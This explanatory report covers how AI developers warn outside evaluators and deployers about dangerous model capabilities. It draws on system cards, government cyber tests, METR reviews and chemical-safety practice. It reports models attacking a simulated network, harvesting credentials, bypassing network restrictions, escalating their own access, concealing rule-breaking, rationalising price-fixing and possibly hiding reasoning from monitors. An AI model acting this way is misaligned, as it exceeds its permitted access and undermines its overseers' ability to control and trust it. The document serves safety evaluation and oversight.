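# How AI developers warn outside evaluators and deployers about dangerous model capabilities

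## Who must be warned, and about what

Companies that train large AI models test them before release and sometimes find dangers. For example, a model may be able to break into a computer network, or may take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Outside testers who may run the model with its protections switched off need to know about these dangers, as do businesses that may connect it to their own files, accounts and customers. Hazard communication, a term from chemical safety, means warning the people who will handle the source of a danger, in a form they can act on.

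### The parties and the chain between them

The developer trains the model and tests it first. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that also test it. Some are private firms and others are public bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes these evaluators from "second-party" contractors and lists their lack of commercial ties to the developer as one of their strengths, though they still depend on the developer for access and permission. The distinction matters much more for the credibility of the results than for safety during the test, since a hired contractor running a dangerous model needs the same warning as a government institute.

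A deployer uses someone else's model in its own product or operations. Examples include a bank that uses a rented model to search its own software for flaws and a company that builds a customer assistant on one.

A model can reach users through companies other than its developer, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic, the developer, announced the model on 7 April 2026 but decided against general release because of its jump in capabilities. It explained the decision in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead offered the model to selected partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft among them. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or through the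 cloud platforms of AWS, Google and Microsoft, so these three companies both use the model and supply it to others.

Each platform wrote its own description of the model for customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says the model can find sophisticated vulnerabilities and demonstrate that they are exploitable. The technical documentation, AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, begins its description with "According to Anthropic", which at least shows that the information is second-hand. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026) has nearly the same sentence without the attribution. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced Google Cloud's private preview for a select group of customers. A customer who reads only the platform's page depends on the platform to have included whatever matters from the developer's page.

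The chain can extend beyond the deployer, which may hire a contractor to connect the model to its systems. The contractor's engineers then decide what the model can access, perhaps without ever having seen the system card. Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations to its Claude Mythos preview, including power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Such a check informs the developer about the recipient, but the developer must still warn the recipient about the model.

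### What a warning can carry

A warning may describe what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which safeguards are on, and how uncertain the finding is. People often confuse these kinds of information.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. A propensity is the way a model tends to behave when it could act in several ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires judging the system's propensity to use it. Propensity matters most when the model is acting on its own initiative. A criminal directing the model supplies the intent, so the capability is enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses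 on that model's propensities, asking what it will do when someone gives it a difficult goal, some autonomy and constraints that do not hold perfectly.

Safeguards are measures around a model that block or detect harmful use, such as classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Developers give some evaluators and partners reduced-safeguard access, with some of these measures switched off. This is useful because when a classifier stops an attack halfway, the evaluator learns that the classifier works but learns little about what the model could have done without it. However, the evaluator may then be handling a more dangerous version than any ordinary customer will use. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in one of the 2026 cyber-test incidents, AISI had deliberately disabled the provider's cyber safeguards and enabled internet access,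 a setup that AISI said did not reflect commercial use. If a warning omits the state of the safeguards, a deployer may assume that the unprotected result applies to the product it is buying, or an evaluator may assume that the version on its own machines will behave as well as the product.

Uncertainty is the easiest of the four to leave out, because a finding reads better without it. *The Singapore Consensus* holds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after release. A finding of no dangerous capability therefore reflects the tests as much as the model.

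Evaluators and deployers need different information. An evaluator needs to know the highest capability anyone has seen in the model, any sign that it oversteps its instructions, and the exact configuration the evaluator will receive. A deployer needs to know how the model behaves in ordinary work, which safeguards remain active on the access route it has bought, and which uses the developer never tested. Some information that helps evaluators should probably not go to every deployer. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

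### One result, two readings

AISI published the best-known test of Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a practice system.

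The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which was built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

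AISI concluded that, once it has network access, the model can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended business systems. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI's post gives strong evidence of capability and openly acknowledges that defenders were absent. It gives almost no evidence about propensity, because the model was following AISI's instructions. It also does not state which safeguards were on. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

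An evaluator about to test the same model needs containment that holds even when the model performs at its best. Evaluators run many attempts, and at a 30% success rate the chance of at least one complete takeover in ten independent attempts is about 97%. Failed attempts can also do harm. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each. On a real network, an intruder who gets that far has already done damage. The evaluator should therefore assume that the model can exploit any weakly defended machine it can reach, including the evaluator's own. The evaluator should keep outside connections closed unless the test needs them, keep real credentials out of the environment, and have someone with the authority to stop the run watch it. The test did not address whether the model *wants*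 to get out, so these precautions should not depend on the answer.

For a deployer, the AISI result bears on what permissions to give the model. It shows how useful the model's access could be to someone who misdirects it, whether a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen account, or an outsider who plants instructions in a document the model reads. It is not evidence that the model will attack anything while reviewing code or repairing flaws, which is what a deployer will normally ask it to do. A model that reviews one code repository should have access to that repository but not an administrator's password for the network. A person should approve changes to live systems before the model makes them, and logs should record what it did. AISI's advice to organisations covers security updates, access controls, configuration and logging, but it addresses organisations mainly as possible targets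 of an attacker with such a model, so a company deploying the model has to work out for itself what permissions to grant.

A recipient who hears only "about 30%" cannot tell whether to worry about a model's skill or its behaviour. AISI's three in ten is the success rate at an attack it had ordered, while a similar figure from Anthropic is a rate of harmful conduct. eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with a later model, Mythos 5.1, against roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

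The version matters too. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance on samples this small, but anyone still relying on the April post would have believed that the model could not finish "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence, describes sceptics who dispute how exceptional the model was. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. They may be right, but evaluators would still need the same containment for both models, because GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

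### Where the term comes from

The term "hazard communication" comes from chemical safety, where the practice is most developed. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, established its Hazard Communication Standard in 1983 and aligned it in 2012 with the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) (OSHA, 2024). Manufacturers and importers classify the hazards of what they sell and prepare labels and safety data sheets. Employers train their workers and keep the labels and sheets available to them. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* sums up this arrangement as a move from "the right to know" to "the right to understand".

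The label carries a signal word ("danger" for more severe hazards, "warning" for less severe ones), a pictogram, a standard statement of the hazard and the precautions to take. The data sheet gives more detail under 16 fixed headings, including first aid, storage and toxicology. Under the 2012 text of the standard, which OSHA amended in 2024, distributors must pass data sheets on, and employers may not remove or deface the label on an incoming container unless they immediately mark it again. On a shared site, an employer must have a way to tell other employers, such as a construction contractor, what precautions their workers need. A manufacturer may keep a chemical's identity off the sheet as a trade secret, but must still disclose its properties and effects.

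The GHS originated in a mandate from the 1992 Earth Summit, and a UN sub-committee adopted it in December 2002. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), published by the UN training institute UNITAR, stresses that the GHS "is not a regulation or a standard". Governments choose provisions from it and write them into their own rules. UNITAR also acknowledges that a data sheet usually cannot cover the particular workplace where someone will use the product, so the employer has to add its own protective measures and training. An AI developer is in much the same position, since it cannot know what permissions each customer will grant its model.

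No common system like the GHS binds AI developers. They share no hazard classes or signal words, and no internationally agreed data sheet accompanies a model down the supply chain. Developers do have some duties to pass on documents. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, to give documentation on capabilities and limitations to companies that build those models into their own systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities and little consistency between developers' reports. The comparison with chemicals is also imperfect. The GHS classifies intrinsic properties, such as a solvent's flammability, which does not change from month to month, but a model's hazard changes with its version, its safeguards and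 the tools that people connect to it. OSHA's standard can also draw on existing scientific literature and requires no new testing, whereas the developer's own tests may be most of the evidence about a new model.

### How a warning fails

A developer may fail to send a warning because it has no duty to, no channel for it, or no named person to receive it. *The California Report* calls infrastructure for telling affected parties about vulnerabilities "sorely needed". Existing voluntary commitments are partial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops models, had committed to notifying other developers, but not government authorities, of severe hazards. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, including on "capabilities of concern".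 The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the sharing began as a pilot among six member companies. All six are developers, so a small evaluator or a hospital that rents a model gets nothing directly from the pilot.

A warning that is accurate when it leaves the developer can also become misleading as people pass it on. Someone may shorten it and drop the version number, the state of the safeguards or the number of attempts. "Completed a simulated network attack" overstates AISI's finding if the reader never learns that nobody was defending the network. "Failed in most attempts" is equally true but badly understates the finding. Too much information can weaken a warning as well. The Frontier Model Forum warns of over-sharing, in which information arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's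 decision.

Even a warning that arrives intact can fail if nobody acts on it. An evaluator might read the AISI result but leave the test machines connected to the office network. A deployer's legal team might file the system card without showing it to the engineers, who then give the model an administrator account. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between having a way to receive incident reports and having the capacity to act on them.

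After an accident, these failures can look identical because the recipient was unprepared in every case. Telling them apart requires a record of what the developer knew, what reached the recipient, and what the recipient then changed. The failures also need different remedies. A developer that sent nothing needs a duty to warn or a channel for doing so, while a clearer document will not help an evaluator who had no authority to disconnect the machines.

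## How a test result becomes a written warning

A finding about a dangerous model starts as a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did during a task. Few people outside the developer see these transcripts. Most instead read a system card or a risk report, which the developer writes after its staff have summarised the transcripts and judged the results against the company's own thresholds. Each step shortens the finding, and some of the omitted information could have helped an evaluator or deployer.

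### From transcripts to a judgement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise them and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. Anthropic needed a filter because nobody could have read the whole set, but researchers might never have seen a behaviour that Opus 4.6 failed to recognise as odd.

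Anthropic also had to condense findings quickly, in a 24-hour review held before staff could use the model widely in the company's own systems. Teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel and combined the results into a single recommendation that research leadership go ahead. They had found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because it was rare, because the automated tests imitate very long sessions badly, and because the short window encouraged teams to focus on blatant failures.

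The developer next judges whether the results cross a threshold, and the evidence for that judgement can be reduced to a single number. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. The company reported that none of 16 participants thought better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a third-party evaluator, checked that claim against the model's system card. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that three of the participants had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the number of positive answers fell from five in one public document to zero in the next. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on these participants,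 though they may also have misread the question the first time.

Thresholds also cover only the dangers a company has chosen to write them for. Anthropic's come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February lists the policy's four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber skills, but the policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Someone who read only the policy verdicts would have seen that catastrophic risks "remain low" and missed the main reason for the restricted release.

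### What the published documents contain

The Mythos Preview system card is more than 240 pages long but omits important details. Its passage on outside cyber tests appears to cover the AISI exercise, since the results and conclusions match. Anthropic kept the caveat about missing defences but did not name the tester. It also reported that the model "solved" a simulated corporate network but did not give the number of attempts, so a reader of the card alone cannot judge how often the attack would succeed.

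Different parts of the card also describe different versions of the model. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, results come from the final version with safeguards. The exceptions include some of the most important findings. The chapter on alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, discusses earlier versions, and some of the tests under the scaling policy used a version with no safeguards.

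A risk report covers more than one model. Anthropic's February report assesses all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, along with its security and monitoring. The report rates the risk in each category: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

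These verdicts have limited use for someone about to run the model. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model could wreck an evaluator's network or delete a customer's database without changing the verdict. The scale is also coarse. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the rating stayed at "very low" even though the company thought the risk had risen.

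Small differences in wording can also affect what a reader relies on. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system.

### The earlier passages on recklessness and biased reasoning

After Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests, Anthropic identified two problems in their behaviour. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic added that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both, citing Mythos Preview's search for user credentials and Claude Fable 5's rationalising of price-fixing in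 a business test. Its claim about the earlier cards is better supported for recklessness than for biased reasoning.

Anthropic writes on page 56 of the Mythos Preview card that earlier versions of the model had searched low-level process data for credentials "across a number of instances". In several cases they reached resources that the company had intentionally withheld, including credentials for messaging services and source control. Anthropic does not give a rate for this behavior. On page 58 it urges outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

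Anthropic gives rates for related behaviour, mostly in earlier versions of the model, but calculates them in different ways. A completion here is a single output from the model.

| Behaviour | Frequency given | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around network restrictions in training | Attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes, successes in about 0.01% | 66 |
| Escalating its own access when blocked in training | About 0.2% of training episodes | 66 |
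| Trying to bypass restrictions in internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | 64 |
| Breaking a rule and trying to conceal it in internal testing | Under 0.001% of interactions | 55 |
| Searching process data for credentials | "A number of instances" | 56 |

The network figure, which amounts to one attempt in every 2,000 episodes, is probably the most useful to an evaluator. An evaluation can involve many runs, and if they resembled those training episodes, a thousand independent runs would have about a 39% chance of including at least one attempt. Anthropic also warned that prompts telling models not to escalate their access did not always work. It said bypass attempts in internal use were most common when the model lacked the access a task required or when an outage or bug blocked it.

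An evaluator could have acted on all of this. It strengthens the case for tight containment and implies that a task with no permitted solution is itself a hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, later addressed the second point by asking outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable before running it.

But an evaluator could have reached these conclusions in April only by combining passages several pages apart in a very long document. The surrounding text was also partly reassuring. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and wrote that all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. However, the same opening passage warned that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released, because a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong.

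The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for selected partners, while Fable 5 has them. In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The warning is prominent, but it doesn't give a rate or describe the circumstances, so an evaluator would know to be careful but not what to change.

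The evidence that Anthropic had warned about biased reasoning is weaker. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical before doing it. That gives reason to expect the model to reason its way out of a principle, but someone preparing a cyber test would be unlikely to infer that a model might explain away signs that it had reached the real internet. The June summary arguably suggests instead a model that knows it is breaking a rule.

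METR came closer in its March 2026 review, where it observed that Opus 4.6 often seemed to rationalise incomplete solutions, for example by describing a problem as "expected" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed the objection containing this remark from a second review. But it published both and recommends that readers use the earlier one (METR, 2026).

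Better-written cards could have made known behaviour easier to find and act on, but they could not have conveyed a severity that Anthropic had not yet seen. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

### Public and confidential versions

Developers sometimes let an outside reviewer read what they have cut from a public risk report. METR has read the material cut from two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

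METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. The public version of the report left out details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and the status of internal research. METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

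METR found the redactions justified, but it recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information on capability differences between models, because METR's conclusions depended partly on it. Anthropic then added a public description of what it had shared.

METR's questions revealed something more important than the redactions did. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. Such penalties could teach a model to keep its misbehaviour out of the written reasoning that people monitor. Anthropic first replied that training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Reading the redacted passages would not have revealed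 this, because Anthropic's first answer was wrong too.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation is a test, might never appear in the model's written reasoning. If so, the alignment tests could make the model look better behaved than it is.

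For the March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that were redacted from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

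Other unpublished information mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers led it to drop or soften several objections. It learned that experiments on the model's ability to complete covert side tasks had methodological problems, so the true performance was probably lower than the published score. It also received more details about Opus 4.6's tendency to acquire API keys, the credentials that let software use a service, including that the tendency had no clear source. An evaluator would want those details before giving the model access to a live key. METR's review discloses that the tendency exists, but not the details. Anthropic marks its redactions in the report, so readers know that something is missing, but it doesn't mark information that it shared only in correspondence. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of that information.

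METR again accepted the overall verdict, "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections: the alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do autonomously. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an evaluator working before release does not have.

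METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training, and it wants Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not block them. The two reviews are good evidence that Anthropic did not use redactions to hide much worse findings, but METR cannot share what it read with the next evaluator.

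### How complete the documentation is

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how well public sources document AI test results in general. They gathered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standardised tests). They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as how the tester prompted the model.

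At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where developers and third parties both reported comparable results, third parties filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers could seldom compare sources. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

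Missing settings can make a warning unsafe to rely on. An evaluator who cannot reproduce a developer's highest score may conclude that the model is weaker than it is and choose weaker containment. But the study covers benchmarks of all kinds, so its figures may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities. It also measures whether information is present, not whether engineers who read it set up safer tests. STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, addresses part of the problem, but Reuel and colleagues list it as a partial framework with no tool for monitoring what developers report.

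Without a common format, readers also have to organise the findings themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, made a table to match findings in the Mythos Preview card with its indicators for loss of control.

### How much detail to give

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR (2026) describes a case in which secrecy is easy to defend. METR tested the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, found several new vulnerabilities, and gave Anthropic a 26-page report. Anthropic had patched only some of the vulnerabilities when METR published its summary, so releasing the full report could have shown others how to evade the monitoring. Even within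 METR, only some staff received a copy, which was redacted.

The argument against giving only a label is that the recipient cannot act on it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a label can also distract from the detail beneath it. The report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most press coverage focused on Anthropic raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The outlet considered a disclosure in Section 4 more serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors. A deployer could respond to that disclosure by asking whether the classifiers are active on its own access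 route, but it is hard to think of any precaution that follows from a change from "very low" to "low".

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. An AI developer could keep its training methods private, as with trade secrets on chemical data sheets, and still tell recipients how the model behaves, in which version, how often and under what conditions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already published the network figure, the conditions that made bypass attempts more likely, and the warning about prompts, so it could have put them on a single page for evaluators without revealing anything new.

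Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to handle. An evaluator who relies on a monitor needs to know what it misses, but the same information would help an attacker. METR's test for redactions weighs the developer's interests against society's interest in transparency, so it does not settle whether evaluators should be told. A passage that would teach the public almost nothing could be essential to the few people about to run the model. The developer can give it to them in confidence, as Anthropic already does with some outside reviewers, but confidentiality can also keep a warning from the people who need it. When Anthropic shared its draft report in 2025, only a small team within METR could read it at first. If an evaluator's engineers are outside such a group, they will build the test environment without the warning.

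## What outside evaluators are told before they test

An evaluator usually signs a confidentiality agreement before the developer tells it anything about an unreleased model. The two sides then choose which version of the model to test and with which safeguard settings, and the developer supplies background information. The evaluator runs its tests and sends a draft report to the developer for review. The developer could mention a known danger at any of these points, but the evaluator can't use the warning to design the test environment unless it hears about the danger before testing begins.

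### The contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators must keep confidential information secret and use it only in their work for OpenAI. This covers unreleased models, their outputs, anything evaluators create or discover by using them, and the terms of the agreement. Evaluators may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed the draft and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and evaluators may disclose information when a law or court order requires it.

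These terms make it easier for OpenAI to warn an evaluator but harder for the evaluator to warn anyone else. For example, if an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model probes the network for a way out, that finding is confidential, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to tell another firm that is about to test the same model. The excerpts contain no exception for urgent safety warnings, though the full contracts may. A clause letting evaluators of the same model exchange safety information would have little downside for the developer, since all of them have already signed confidentiality agreements.

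Access to models affects evaluators' independence more than payment does. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it uses access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, so it may press less hard for answers.

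### The version and its settings

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are public or ready for release, and it grants deeper access when a test requires it. In 2025, organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks received the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A natural time for a developer to warn evaluators is when it grants deeper access, because its staff are already deciding which protections to remove.

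Even careful readers can be unsure which version of a model an evaluator tested. Commenting for METR on a forum, Sato confirmed that METR's GPT-5 report covered the gpt-5-thinking variant and agreed that it would be good to specify this. OpenAI's system card was clearer about the variant.

### Background information

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for what evaluators receive. It defines three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. At AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access and can query the model and read its outputs. AL2 gives "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings, and AL3 gives "white-box" access to all of them.

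| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, chain of thought, a version that refuses nothing, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, classifier responses | Full internal states, custom training methods, direct access to classifiers |
| Training data | Topics left out, dual-use topics included, areas covered in safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
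| Setup | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about results, dangerous propensities and methods of drawing out capabilities | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of measures, their design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
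| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives the evaluator access to the most hazardous version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and lets the evaluator turn off the classifiers. But the evaluator gets only assertions about the developer's own tests, and these assertions may be just yes-or-no answers. The evaluator could learn that the developer had found a dangerous propensity, but not how often the behaviour occurred or what triggered it. Evaluators get a description of the test methods at AL2 and the transcripts at AL3.

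Charnock and colleagues count "known vulnerabilities" in safeguards as part of the minimal information a developer might disclose, but leave them out of the lists that define the three levels. This is probably an oversight. They also cite AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that recommends telling evaluators about vulnerabilities where relevant. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, bases its principles on that standard. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, information that included documented vulnerabilities and the design of their safeguards.

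The access levels mainly indicate how accurate an evaluation can be. Charnock and colleagues weigh that accuracy against leaks, misuse by evaluators and demands on the developer's staff, but they do not consider harm the model might do during a test. That omission mattered less when, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluations treated models like chatbots. Evaluators testing a model that can use tools and a network need a warning about its behaviour at every access level, including AL1.

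The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) instead ties access to the purpose of the assessment. An evaluator may confirm the developer's work, test the model with its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum wants evaluators to receive relevant documentation but "only the minimum information necessary".

An evaluator hired to confirm a developer's conclusions may need the developer's methods, results and reasoning. For open-ended testing, the Forum suggests that a representative model and existing documentation may be enough, and that more documentation of known capabilities "may potentially be helpful". Someone reviewing documents could therefore know more about the model's behaviour than someone running it on a simulated network. The Forum also suggests giving a list of known vulnerabilities to people who try to break the safeguards, but its reason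 is to avoid duplicated effort.

The "minimum necessary" rule would be reasonable if it included whatever evaluators need to contain the model. The Forum makes evaluators responsible for security and requires them to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. But they can hardly show that their environment will contain a behaviour nobody has told them about.

### Time to read and test

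The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators often get much less time. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days. They report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

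Irregular, a private company that tests models for leading developers, works to even shorter deadlines. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours for testing that generally involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. Even 72 hours is only about a tenth of 20 business days, which span four calendar weeks. In that time, a company can run tests it has already built but has little time to question the developer or redesign an environment. Reading the system card for Mythos Preview would take eight hours at two minutes a page. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

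Charnock and colleagues say extra information is less valuable when evaluators have no time to review it, but also that richer information can partly make up for a short test by helping evaluators interpret their results faster. Both can be true because some information takes much longer to review than other information. An engineer can read a one-page account of how a model misbehaves before setting up the first run, while a large set of transcripts may take weeks to study.

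Large amounts of material can also overwhelm investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

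### METR's questions to OpenAI

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is an early example of an evaluator asking for specific assurances. METR examined whether GPT-5, or models that would soon follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. It used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But conclusions drawn from a model's reasoning are reliable only to the extent that the reasoning is honest, which depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

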